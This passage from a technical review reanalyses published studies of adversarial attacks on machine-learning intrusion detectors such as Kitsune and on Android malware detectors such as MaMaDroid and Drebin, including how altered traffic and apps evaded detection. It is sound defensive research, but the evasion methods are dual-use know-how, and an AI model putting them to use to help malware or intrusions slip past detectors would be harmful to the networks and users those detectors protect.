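Accuracy gives the larger class more weight, while the AUC weights both equally. Since accuracy is lower than the AUC, the detector must have done worse on the larger class. The weighted precision of 74.82% gives a third equation, so we can solve for all three unknowns and get p ≈ 52.5%, r_A ≈ 30% and r_B ≈ 97%. For every 1,000 inputs, that means roughly the following.

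| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Total | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 155 | 370 | 525 | 29.5% |
| B | 13 | 462 | 475 | 97.3% |

The calculation did not use the published F1, so it can serve as a check. F1 is 44.7% for class A and 70.7% for class B. The average weighted by class size is 57.1%, which matches the published 57.11%.

The PGD and JSMA results imply the same class share, as expected if all the attacks used one test set. The detector recognised about 25% of class A and 92% of class B under PGD, and 39% and 98% under JSMA. The JSMA figures imply an F1 of about 63.7%, so the printed 66.33% is probably a mistake. The FGSM figures fit this class share only roughly, with recognition rates of about 26% and 93%. Before any attack, the detector recognised 98% to 99% of each class.

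These averages treat the two classes alike, so they would be the same whether class A was malicious or benign, but the difference matters a lot to whoever runs the detector.

| After the CW attack | If A is malicious | If A is benign |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 70% | 3% |
| FPR | 3% | 70% |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 92% | 56% |
| F1 for the malicious class | 45% | 71% |

The published accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC are the same in two different cases. In one, most attacks go undetected. In the other, the detector still catches nearly all attacks but also flags most harmless flows.

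Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, counted about 84% benign flows in a corrected and cleaned version of CICIDS-2017. The benign share was 77% in the Tuesday and Wednesday recordings, which Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) used in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*. A random sample would therefore be mostly benign. A share of 52.5% suggests that Roshan and colleagues selected or balanced their subset in some way, so the dataset's class balance doesn't show which class was slightly larger in that subset.

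The published numbers alone don't show whether class A is malicious or benign. The written conclusion doesn't help either, since it mentions both benign flows misclassified as attacks and attacks misclassified as benign. The ROC plot could settle the question: class A is malicious if the CW curve bends at an FPR of 3% and a recall of 30%, and benign if it bends at an FPR of 70% and a recall of 97%.

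### Why accuracy did not fall to zero

An attack on both classes can lower accuracy to zero, and the CW attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so accuracy should have fallen close to zero. Attacks have lowered the accuracy of other detectors much further. In *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) used the same toolbox on a network trained on NSL-KDD, an older collection of traffic records. At the largest changes they allowed, FGSM lowered the network's accuracy from 99.61% to 14.13%, and PGD lowered it to 8.85%. About 53% of their test records were normal traffic, so an attack on the malicious records alone could not have lowered accuracy this far.

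The CW attack changed the predictions of Roshan and colleagues' detector for about 70% of class A samples but hardly any class B samples. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which could have several causes.

The attack may have stopped too early. Roshan and colleagues do not state the number of iterations, the confidence margin or how they searched for c. ART's version of CW also did worse than other versions in AttackBench.

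It is also unclear whether the attack had access to the logits. The network ends in a sigmoid, and the paper doesn't mention removing it for the attack. If the toolbox received the sigmoid's output, the attack's loss compared probabilities, which made the attack much less reliable in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

Neither explanation accounts for the other attacks, which also left class B mostly intact. The cause may therefore lie in the network, whose gradients for class B may round to zero, as they did in the ballot networks of Mahmood and colleagues. Rerunning CW on the logits with many more iterations, and counting its successes separately for each class, would show whether class B is harder to attack. Until then, the 61.74% is only an upper limit on the detector's accuracy under an unlimited attack.

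### Retraining on adversarial examples

Roshan and colleagues used adversarial training as a defence. They retrained their network with correctly labelled examples from all four attacks and measured its accuracy again.

| Attack | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.95% | 98.70% |
| JSMA | 66.58% | 98.47% |
| PGD | 56.81% | 98.68% |
| CW | 61.74% | 71.56% |

Retraining seems to have solved the problem for three of the attacks but not for CW. With the class share held at 52.5%, the published accuracy and precision after retraining imply that the network recognised about 48% of class A and 98% of class B under CW. These rates also reproduce the published F1 of 69.86%. The larger error rate therefore fell from about 70% to 52%, though it is still unclear whether this is the FNR or the FPR.

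Even the three good results are weak evidence of how the retrained network would perform against a real attacker. According to the pseudocode, Roshan and colleagues made the adversarial examples once, against the original network, and used the same examples to test the retrained one. The test shows that those examples no longer work, but an adaptive attacker would make new ones against the retrained network, and the test doesn't measure whether those are harder to find.

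The pseudocode alters the test flows, retrains the network on them, and then tests it on the same flows. If the actual program did this too, the network had been trained on the test inputs and their correct labels. A network can learn to recognise such inputs without becoming any harder to fool. After retraining, accuracy under FGSM was 98.70%, slightly higher than the original network's accuracy on unaltered flows. That would be surprising if the attack were as strong as possible against the retrained network, because an attacker can always leave a flow unchanged.

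FGSM, and often PGD, shifts features by equal amounts, which can leave a regular pattern that a network could learn to detect. CW makes a different and usually smaller change to each flow, which leaves less of a pattern to learn and might also explain why CW stands out. Roshan and colleagues do not test this explanation. They also do not report the retrained network's accuracy on unaltered flows, so readers cannot tell whether retraining lowered it.

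Debicha and colleagues tested adversarial training more thoroughly, though not with CW. They mixed PGD examples into the training data, varying the examples' strength and their share of the data (from 30% to 90%), then tested the retrained networks against increasingly strong PGD attacks. Retraining helped against small changes, but strong enough attacks still reduced accuracy considerably. Using stronger training examples improved robustness up to a point, but increasing their share of the data made no consistent difference. Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell slightly.

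Vitorino and colleagues had better results with a narrower attack. Their method, A2PM, randomly changes the features of malicious flows for up to 50 rounds, within ranges and combinations that occur in the data. They attacked a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a small neural network. When the attack aimed to get malicious flows classified as benign, both models ended with very low accuracy on the CICIDS-2017 flows. After retraining with one altered copy of each malicious flow, the forest kept its accuracy of 99.91% through all 50 rounds.

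That test used new examples made against the retrained forest, but the attacker made them with A2PM, the same method that had produced the training examples. A2PM changes features at random and doesn't search for the model's weakest point. The result therefore shows that the forest learned to handle this kind of change, but not how it would perform against an attack that searched for errors more efficiently.

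### When accuracy hides missed attacks

Vitorino and colleagues calculated accuracy on the malicious flows alone because overall accuracy would have been misleading. Benign traffic made up 77% of their CICIDS-2017 flows, and A2PM altered only malicious flows, so overall accuracy could have stayed as high as 77% even if every altered flow had evaded detection.

For attacks that aimed for any wrong class, the researchers also reported macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes. Unlike a weighted average, it gives a rare type of attack as much influence as benign traffic. It doesn't show how many attacks the detector missed, because it also falls when the detector mistakes one type of attack for another, and the operator would still get an alarm in that case.

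The simplest solution is to report false positives and false negatives separately. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), a study of detectors for networks inside vehicles, does this both before and under adversarial attack. About 97% of its data is benign. Even before any adversarial attack, the deep neural network raised fewer false alarms than the simpler models but missed considerably more attacks, a difference that accuracy could hide.

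A test set with almost no benign traffic causes different problems. In *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (2021), Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on Bot-IoT, a collection of traffic from a simulated network of internet-connected devices. They used a targeted version of FGSM and increased its strength until it could shift each feature by half its range. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 92.7%, and the published recall from 99.6% to 56.3%. They warn that organisations that would accept any detector with an accuracy above 90% might be missing many attacks.

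The warning is reasonable, but these figures don't support it. Only 107 of the 733,705 test flows were benign, so if the network had caught 56.3% of the attacks, its accuracy would also have been about 56%. At an accuracy of 92.7%, it misclassified about 53,600 flows, of which at most 107 can be false alarms. The FNR was therefore about 7.3%, up from 0.4% before the attack, when the network mistook 2,955 malicious flows for benign ones.

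The published recall must measure something else. The network has two output nodes, one for each class, and the software may have counted a flow as recognised only if the correct node's output was above 0.5. A flow whose correct node had the higher output, but not above 0.5, would then get the right label and still count against recall. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not describe the calculation in enough detail to confirm this. The test also included only 107 benign flows, which is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

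### Random forests and neural networks

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy before an attack is a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. They trained three models on ACI-IoT-2023, which has about 1.2 million flows covering eleven types of attack and a benign class. They tested the models with FGSM and PGD but not CW. The table shows accuracy in per cent. An ε of 0.01 allows each feature to change by up to a hundredth of its standard deviation.

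| Attack | Neural network | Recurrent network (LSTM) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.98 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 26.8 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4 | 68.6 | 26.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 26.6 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

The forest was the most accurate model at the start but lost 73 points under the smallest change. Raj and colleagues call this the "False Champion Problem". They attribute it to decision trees comparing single features with fixed thresholds, because a tiny change can push a flow across a threshold. They recommend convolutional networks in practice, although the model they call a CNN consists of fully connected layers. Its advantage also depends on the strength of the attack and is gone by the last row.

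Recall again equals accuracy in all their results, so the table doesn't directly show how many malicious flows got past the forest. But benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set, and the forest's accuracy was almost the same under most of the adversarial attacks. A forest that labelled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 of 11.4%. With FGSM at ε = 0.01, the published values are 26.8% and 11.6%. The forest therefore probably let nearly all the altered malicious flows through while raising few false alarms. However, this explanation implies an F1 of about 42% for benign traffic, and Raj and colleagues report one below 40%.

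A forest has no gradient, so Raj and colleagues tested it only with adversarial examples made against the neural network. Its collapse is more striking because an attack designed for the forest itself would normally do more damage. The features they chose may have contributed, since they included each flow's identifier and timestamp, converted to numbers. In a recorded collection, each type of attack tends to occur at particular times, so a forest can learn when attacks happened instead of how they behave. A small shift in the timestamp could then move an attack into a period of benign traffic.

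Zaro removed addresses, identifiers and timestamps from the corrected CICIDS-2017 data and found the opposite ranking. He set each detector's threshold to give an FPR of about 1% and left the benign flows unaltered, so the attacks could change the FNR but not the FPR. The attacks could modify only the 42 features that an attacker can influence, such as the size and timing of the packets they send. At the greatest attack strength in the main comparison, the value of a typical feature could almost double.

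The random forest still detected more than 99% of the altered attacks, even when Zaro attacked it directly with a search that tried values on either side of the trees' thresholds. The most damaging attack reduced a convolutional network's detection rate to 90.9%, raising its FNR from less than 0.1% to about 9%. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the network's detection rate under attack was only 80.3%. Flows from the same session often resemble each other closely, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data, which can make a detector look better than it is.

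The two studies differ in their data, features and permitted changes, so neither proves that one type of model is generally safer. Vitorino and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed between datasets even with a single attack method. On CICIDS-2017, one round of A2PM lowered the forest's accuracy on malicious flows by about 33 points and the neural network's by about 15. On IoT-23, a collection of malware traffic from household devices, the forest's accuracy levelled off at about 86%, while the neural network's eventually fell below 50%.

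## Kitsune, an anomaly detector attacked in both directions

The detectors in the previous section learned from labelled examples of benign and malicious traffic. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector of the same name that learns only from normal traffic and raises an alarm when later traffic differs too much from it. In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran the CW attack on this detector in two experiments, and every attempt succeeded. One experiment produced false alarms and the other probably produced missed intrusions, although the paper's labels suggest the opposite.

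### How Kitsune scores a packet

Kitsune describes each packet by 23 statistics on recent traffic from the same sender, and between that sender and the receiver, including the average packet size, the packet rate and the delays between packets. It calculates each statistic over five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute, which gives 115 features. It then rescales every feature so that the lowest value in training becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A later value outside the training range falls below 0 or above 1.

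The features go to autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrower middle layer. That layer has room only for the common patterns in the training data, so an autoencoder reproduces familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. For an input x with n features and a reconstruction y, the reconstruction error is

s = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

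Suppose an autoencoder with three features turns the normal input (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) into (0.3, 0.4, 0.4), an error of 0.08. If the first feature rises to 3.0, the autoencoder might return (0.9, 0.6, 0.5), an error of 1.22. It cannot return anything close to 3.0 because its output neurons only produce values between 0 and 1.

Kitsune groups related features and gives each group its own autoencoder. A final autoencoder takes all their reconstruction errors as input, and its own reconstruction error is the packet's anomaly score S. The final autoencoder learns how the errors normally vary together, so S can also increase when one error rises without another that usually rises with it.

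Kitsune raises an alarm when the score S ≥ φβ, where φ is the highest score seen in training and β is a sensitivity setting of at least 1. Mirsky and colleagues call this choice of φ naive and suggest fitting a probability distribution to the training scores instead. With the maximum, a single odd packet during training can permanently raise the threshold. Kitsune also assumes that no intruder is active during training.

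Clements and colleagues used one of the nine recordings that Mirsky and colleagues had tested Kitsune on. It comes from a wireless network of nine household devices and three PCs. Mirsky and colleagues infected one of the network's security cameras with Mirai, malware that breaks into devices through their default passwords and scans for more devices to infect. The recording has 764,137 packets, and Kitsune trained on the first 52 minutes.

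### From one score to two logits

The CW attack compares the logits of different classes, but Kitsune has only a single score. Clements and colleagues rebuilt its neural network in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, and added a last layer that turns the score and a threshold T into two logits:

alarm logit = S
no-alarm logit = 2T − S

The alarm logit is the larger one exactly when S is above T. (In the paper's own equation the two labels are the other way round, so that normal packets would set off the alarm and anomalous ones would not.)

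The difference between the logits is 2(S − T), so CW uses f = max(2(S − T), −κ) to silence an alarm and f = max(2(T − S), −κ) to cause one. With κ = 0, the attack stops pushing the score once it reaches the threshold, and with κ = 1 the score has to pass the threshold by 0.5.

Before attacking the detector, Clements and colleagues varied the threshold T from 0 to 20 and measured the share of benign packets that raised an alarm and the share of malicious packets that did not. At T = 0 every packet raises an alarm, because no score is negative. At T = 20 the detector misses every malicious packet. Both rates hardly change over a wide range in between, but minimizing either one greatly increases the other. Accuracy stays roughly level for thresholds below 7, partly because most of the packets are benign.

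Clements and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.05 and 1, and they ran their attacks at 1, the top of that range. This choice affects the attack results as well as the ordinary error rates. With a higher threshold, an attacker has to change a benign input more to cause a false alarm, and a malicious input less to avoid detection.

### Two experiments on the Mirai traffic

Each experiment used 1,000 inputs and four attacks from the CleverHans library: FGSM, JSMA, the L2 version of CW, and the elastic-net method (ENM), which adds the L1 distance to the CW objective so that fewer features change. One experiment started from randomly chosen benign inputs, and the other from the inputs whose scores were closest to the threshold. The distances are averages, and a distance of 1 is the full range of one feature in the training traffic.

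| Attack | Benign inputs: success | Features changed | L2 | Inputs near the threshold: success | Features changed | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100 | 10.8 | 4% | 100 | 7.79 |
| JSMA | 100% | 2.33 | 6.97 | 0% | – | – |
| CW | 100% | 100 | 3.61 | 100% | 100 | 8.50 |
| ENM | 100% | 1.21 | 4.64 | 100% | 8.74 | 8.14 |

On the benign inputs, the attacks had the same success rate but needed different distances. FGSM needed three times the distance of CW because it shifts every feature by the same amount, whether or not this helps. CW also changed all 100 features of the rebuilt network, but most of them only slightly. Its average L∞ distance was 3.49, so a single feature accounts for roughly 93% of the squared length of the change.

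On the inputs near the threshold, FGSM's distance of 7.79 is not directly comparable with CW's 8.50, because it covers only the 40 or so inputs on which FGSM succeeded, and those were probably the easiest. Comparing CW with ENM is fairer, since both attacks succeeded on every input. ENM's changes were smaller in L2, the distance that CW is designed to minimise, so CW did not reach the minimum here, and 8.50 overstates how much change the detector can withstand.

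Clements and colleagues then tuned ENM, which needed a trade-off constant c of about 450 to succeed every time. Raising c into the thousands barely changed the distances, much as in the earlier linear example.

### Which error each experiment measured

Clements and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that gets malicious traffic past the detector (a false negative), and an availability attack as one that makes benign traffic look malicious (a false positive). They then present their results for benign inputs as integrity attacks. This contradicts their definition, because an attack that starts from a benign input and changes the output of a two-class detector can only cause a false positive. The NIST taxonomy defines the terms differently and would class both kinds of attack as integrity attacks.

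Either the heading or the description of the inputs must be wrong, probably the heading. Clements and colleagues attribute the shorter distances in this experiment to the threshold being much closer to the benign data, an explanation that makes sense only if the attack started from benign data. The experiment therefore measures the FPR, which CW raised to 100% on the attacked inputs, and does not measure missed intrusions.

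Clements and colleagues never state the class of the inputs in the experiment near the threshold, labelled "availability". If these inputs had also been benign, they should have been easier to push over the threshold than random benign inputs, because their scores were already close to it. But CW needed more than twice the distance. Clements and colleagues also remark here that many malicious inputs fall outside the range of 0 to 1, and they blame the attacks' difficulties on the gap between benign and malicious data. The inputs were therefore probably malicious, which would mean the experiment measured the FNR.

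The confusion might come from the reversed labels in the equation for the two logits, though nothing in the paper confirms this. Under that equation, the network would label normal packets malicious, so an attack meant to turn "malicious" into "benign" would start from normal traffic.

The mix-up affects the paper's main claim. According to the abstract, an attacker can create malicious inputs that fool the detector by changing as few as 1.38 features on average. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021), a survey of 61 studies, repeats the figure as evidence that attackers can get past Kitsune. But the only results with so few altered features come from the benign inputs or from the tuning of ENM, and the L2 distances from the tuning closely match those for the benign inputs. If the experiment near the threshold did use malicious inputs,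 ENM had to change 8.74 features to get past the detector. Ordinary malicious packets may require more changes, because the experiment used the malicious packets with scores closest to the threshold.

### Why causing an alarm is easier than silencing one

Kitsune's design may explain why the two directions differ. An attacker can cause an alarm by pushing a single feature far enough outside its normal range to spoil its reconstruction. To silence an alarm, the attacker has to correct every feature that contributes much to the reconstruction error and leave the others unchanged.

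The attack results fit this explanation. When CW started from benign inputs, one feature made up nearly all of the change. Near the threshold, the largest change to any feature averaged 5.61 and accounted for only about 44% of the squared length of the total change. FGSM cannot repair only selected features. On the few inputs where it succeeded, it moved all 100 features by 0.78 each, and on most inputs this probably disturbed features that had been normal. It is less clear why JSMA, which does choose its features, failed completely.

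The 100% success rate at causing false alarms also overstates how badly Kitsune failed. An image of a cat is still an image of a cat after a faint perturbation, so a new label is clearly wrong. Here the attack moved one feature by about three and a half times its whole range in normal traffic. Traffic with such a value would be unusual, and Kitsune is meant to report unusual traffic. The alarm counts as an error only because the input was benign before the attack. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of an invisible change applies to images but not to network traffic, and they use distances between features instead.

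### How AUC can stay high when detection fails

Clements and colleagues published a ROC curve for Kitsune before the attacks but not after them. A curve from after the attacks might not have revealed the missed intrusions, because an attack that moves scores just past the threshold hardly changes the ranking of the inputs. The drop in AUC depends on κ and on which inputs the attacker alters.

A hypothetical detector outputs a probability and raises an alarm at 0.5 or above. Before the attack, it gives every malicious input a score of 0.95 and every benign input a score of 0.05.

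| Attack | Malicious score | Benign score | FNR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Malicious inputs, κ = 0 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Malicious inputs, κ = 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Malicious inputs, κ = 3 | 0.047 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Both classes, κ = 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With κ = 0, the detector misses every attack, but its AUC is still perfect, and a threshold of 0.3 would catch them all. With κ = 2, 0.3 is too high, but 0.1 would work. With κ = 3, the malicious inputs score below the benign ones, and no threshold can catch them without flagging the benign inputs too. Attacking both classes has the same effect on AUC even at κ = 0, because the attack moves the inputs of each class just past the threshold to the wrong side.

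Real scores vary more than this, but the pattern is the same. Suppose a κ = 0 attack succeeds on every malicious input, so that they all score just below the threshold. The only benign inputs that still outrank them are those that score at or above it, and these are the false alarms. So

AUC after the attack ≈ 1 − FPR

A detector with an FPR of 1% would have an AUC of about 0.99 while missing everything.

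By the same reasoning, lowering the detection threshold could partly protect Kitsune. Its error rates on unaltered traffic changed little over the middle range of thresholds, and Clements and colleagues considered anything from 0.05 to 1 suitable. A κ = 0 attack against a threshold of 1 leaves malicious packets with scores just under 1. An operator who lowered the threshold to 0.5 would catch them, probably with few extra false alarms. An adaptive attacker would then aim for the new threshold but need a larger perturbation to get below it.

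### Wang's results on NSL-KDD

Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, tested several attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. Alatwi and Morisset report that the network's AUC was 0.94 on unaltered records, 0.80 under CW, 0.50 under JSMA and 0.44 under FGSM. CW, usually the strongest of these three attacks, reduced the AUC the least.

We would expect this order if CW stopped at the threshold. FGSM and JSMA move features in large fixed steps, so both can overshoot and push the scores of malicious records well below those of normal ones. This may be why the AUC under FGSM fell below 0.5.

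However, an AUC of 0.80 could also result from an attack that mostly failed. If CW moved every malicious record to just below the threshold, the FNR would be 100%, and an AUC of 0.80 would mean that about a fifth of the normal records still scored higher, causing many false alarms. Malicious records that the network had already missed would also lower the AUC, so they could explain part of the gap. If CW worked on only 15% of the malicious records but pushed those below all the normal ones, the AUC would be 0.94 × 0.85, which is also 0.80, and the FNR would have risen by at most 15 percentage points. If Wang altered records of both classes, a fully successful attack should have brought the AUC close to zero, so 0.80 would suggest a high rate of failure.

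Alatwi and Morisset do not give the confidence margin, the classes that Wang altered or how he averaged AUC over classes, any of which could decide between these explanations. They report that adversarial examples lowered the detection of denial-of-service attacks from 93% to 24%, but not which attack method caused the drop. If it was CW, AUC and FNR diverged in Wang's experiment. The explanation fits the ranking of the attack methods, but the published averages do not confirm it.

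The same doubt applies to a later comparison by Martins and colleagues, also described by Alatwi and Morisset, which tested six types of detector with FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and CW on denial-of-service traffic. The AUC of an autoencoder-based model fell by only 1% on each of two datasets, and Alatwi and Morisset call it the most robust of the six. The small change in AUC could mean that the attacks failed, or that they succeeded but stopped at the threshold. Supporting the claim of robustness therefore requires an FNR at a fixed threshold.

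### From altered features to real packets

Clements and colleagues altered the features that Kitsune calculates from packets and feeds to its neural network, rather than the packets themselves. They argue that someone who understands the calculation could create traffic with the required features, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that a distance between features does not translate directly into a change to the traffic, and that their experiments do not cover how the altered traffic would affect the receiving device.

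The translation is difficult because the features depend on each other. For each stream of traffic, Kitsune keeps a count w, a sum of packet sizes LS and a sum of squared sizes SS, all of which fade over time, instead of storing past packets. The mean is LS/w and the variance is SS/w − (LS/w)². In a simple example without fading, a sender has sent nine packets of 100 bytes, followed by one of 600 bytes.

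| | After nine packets | After the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 | 10 |
| Mean size | 100 bytes | 150 bytes |
| Standard deviation | 0 bytes | 150 bytes |

A single packet changes three statistics in each of the five time windows, and it also changes the separate statistics that Kitsune keeps for the sender and for each connection. When ENM changes one feature and leaves the other 99 alone, there may therefore be no sequence of packets that would produce the result. The tests with altered features overstate what an attacker could do with the same perturbation, but evasion in real traffic may still be possible.

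Some researchers have tried to make feature attacks more realistic. Alatwi and Morisset describe a version of CW by Teuffenbach and colleagues that weights groups of features by how easily an attacker can change them, and limits how many features change and by how much. This excludes many impossible inputs but still produces no packets. Another method in the survey, FlowMerge, combines the features of a malicious flow with those of a real flow from the class the attacker wants to imitate. Adversarial training made the network more resistant to CW and other general attacks, but not to FlowMerge. A defence tested only on unrestricted feature changes may therefore fail against more realistic ones.

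Other attacks in the survey change the traffic itself, and three of them used Kitsune or its recordings:

- Han and colleagues altered malicious traffic automatically while trying to preserve its function. More than 97% of it evaded detection in half of their test cases.
- Qiu and colleagues trained a copy of Kitsune with a tenth of the original training data and used it to find the most influential features. They then attacked in both directions, hiding botnet traffic and making a harmless video stream raise alarms, and report success rates above 95%.
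- Sharon and colleagues changed only the timing of malicious packets, not their content. Their attack, TANTRA, succeeded 99.99% of the time against a group of detectors that included Kitsune's neural network.

These attacks show that Kitsune is also vulnerable to inputs that real traffic could produce. None of them is the CW attack, though, so they do not show that the distances of 3.61 and 8.50 mean anything for real traffic.

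An intruder's altered traffic must also still carry out the attack after evading the detector. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Neural Network Detectors for Network Attacks*, claim that no earlier method could create malicious packets that both evade a neural network and compromise the target machine. TANTRA seems to contradict this, because it leaves the content of every packet intact. But changing the timing of packets can also make an attack fail. A flood that overwhelms a server by sending packets quickly might not work if the attacker slows it down to look normal, and an evasion rate would not reveal this. Zou and colleagues designed their method to meet both conditions and demonstrated it on ARP poisoning, which targets a local network, and DNS cache poisoning, which targets internet names. Both attacks plant false entries in the tables computers use to find each other.

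## Android malware detectors, where the altered program must still run

Altered malware is useful to an attacker only if it still runs and does harm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Android HIV*, adapted the CW attack to meet this requirement and wrote the resulting changes into real Android apps. In the best case for the attacker, the share of malware that the detector MaMaDroid missed rose from 4% to 99%. When they allowed only changes that are harder to filter out, MaMaDroid missed 22% or 59%, depending on the confidence margin κ.

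### What MaMaDroid and Drebin measure

Both detectors examine an app's code without running it. Drebin records which permissions, components, system functions and network addresses the app contains. Each feature is 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is not, and a linear classifier adds up the weights of the items present. On its original dataset of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps, Drebin caught 94% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1%.

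MaMaDroid sorts an app's code into 11 families (or, in a finer mode, 340 packages) and computes the fraction of each family's calls that go to each of the others. If one family makes ten calls, six to family A and four to family B, the fractions are 0.6 and 0.4. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, uses these fractions as features to label the app.

Slightly changing every value, as an attack on an image can, makes no sense for either detector. Drebin's features are binary, such as whether an app has a permission, so an attack can only flip them between 0 and 1. In MaMaDroid, the features of each calling family add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. The altered program must also keep working. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) contrasts this requirement with images, where a perturbation only needs to go unnoticed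 by people.

The malware author has more freedom in another respect. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that no human judges whether a file is malicious by looking at it. A file that still does harm after 1,000 of its bytes are changed is still malware. They nevertheless count changed bytes to gauge how difficult the attack is and to compare defences.

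### The CW attack with additions only

Chen and colleagues let the attack choose how many calls to add, and calculated the features from the new totals:

xᵢ′ = (aᵢ + ωᵢ) / (a + ω), with every ωᵢ ≥ 0

Here aᵢ is the existing number of calls of type i, ωᵢ is the number added, and a and ω are the totals for the same calling family. The attack then minimises

‖ω‖² + c · f(x′)

where f is the untargeted CW loss. The features stay between 0 and 1 automatically, so the attack does not need the tanh substitution. After each step it resets any negative ωᵢ to zero, because deleting calls could break the app. It multiplies c by ten after each failure and stops at the first success, a much coarser search than Carlini and Wagner's, so it may add more calls than necessary.

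Allowing only additions can make a change much more expensive. To lower the feature for family A from 0.6 to 0.3, an attacker with complete freedom could redirect three of the ten calls from A to B. With additions only, the attacker needs ten new calls to B. In general, lowering a feature from p to q this way takes

a × (p/q − 1)

new calls. Lowering it to 0.1 takes 50, and no number of additions can lower it to zero. The cost also grows with the app: if the family already makes 1,000 calls, going from 0.6 to 0.3 takes another 1,000.

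A constraint can never make the smallest successful change smaller, and it may make success impossible. In the linear example used earlier to explain the CW attack, both features had to decrease, so an attacker who could only increase them would fail at any distance. *Phantomware* (2026) likewise notes that for some malware samples, no permitted change may lead to evasion, whatever the search algorithm. So although a success rate below 100% for an unlimited attack is a warning sign with images, with malware it may only mean that no permitted change would have evaded the detector.

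### How much the attacker's knowledge matters

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which features MaMaDroid uses but not its parameters. In some tests the attacker also had MaMaDroid's training data, could submit apps and see how they were classified, or both. The researchers trained a substitute neural network, using other apps when the attacker lacked the training data. They then ran the attack on the substitute and relied on the altered apps to fool MaMaDroid as well.

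The test set contained 1,000 malicious apps, and Chen and colleagues checked by hand that each one could be installed and started. The detector's training set contained 4,560 other malicious apps and 5,879 benign ones. The table shows the percentage of malware that evaded the 11-family version of MaMaDroid with each of four kinds of classifier, given as CW / JSMA. The nearest-neighbour classifiers label an app according to the most similar apps in the training data.

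| Classifier | No attack | Features only | Plus training data | Plus answers | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4 | 56 / 62 | 58 / 80 | 99 / 72 | 99 / 89 |
| Support vector machine | 6 | 10 / 75 | 27 / 96 | 99 / 76 | 99 / 96 |
| 1 nearest neighbour | 8 | 15 / 61 | 18 / 76 | 63 / 70 | 76 / 85 |
| 3 nearest neighbours | 11 | 14 / 58 | 16 / 78 | 64 / 70 | 83 / 86 |

CW benefited most from access to MaMaDroid's answers, which let the attack continue until MaMaDroid itself made a mistake. Without that access, CW stopped once it had fooled the substitute model, and many of its examples did not fool MaMaDroid. JSMA gained more from access to the training data, and it did better than CW whenever the attacker could not see MaMaDroid's answers. A CW result against a detector is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the attacker knew.

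### Low and high confidence

The results above rely on a flaw in how MaMaDroid groups code, which let the attacker make added calls appear to come from any family. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could block most of these changes, but they expect attackers to find ways around it. In a second test, they added only calls that came from the app's own code, and ran CW with κ = 0 and κ = 100.

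| Classifier | Missed before | Missed, κ = 0 | Calls added | Missed, κ = 100 | Calls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 22% | 50 | 59% | 2,021 |
| Support vector machine | 6% | 18% | 30 | 64% | 281 |
| 1 nearest neighbour | 8% | 29% | 24 | 53% | 671 |
| 3 nearest neighbours | 11% | 28% | 25 | 45% | 824 |

A higher κ made the examples transfer better, as it had with distilled image networks, but it also required many more added calls. Against the random forest, the attack needed 40 times as many to raise the share of missed malware from 22% to 59%. Chen and colleagues argue that the number hardly matters because a program inserts the calls. That is true of the attacker's effort, but a defender could look for thousands of calls that do nothing.

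### The Drebin results come from another attack

Chen and colleagues also report that Drebin's detection rate fell from 97% to 1% under JSMA, an attack that changes one feature at a time from 0 to 1 and so suits Drebin's yes-or-no features. An attacker with the training data and access to Drebin's answers got 99% of the malware through by adding 3.5 features on average, while one who knew only the features got 60% through. Drebin is therefore easy to evade, but these results don't measure how well CW works against it.

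In another test on Drebin, restricting which features the attacker could change also weakened transfer from the substitute model. When the attacker could alter only 104 features, all of them standard system permissions, 91% of the malware fooled the substitute but only 9% fooled Drebin. With 1,450 features available, including permissions defined by app developers, 97.7% fooled the substitute and 74% fooled Drebin.

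### From evasion rate to accuracy

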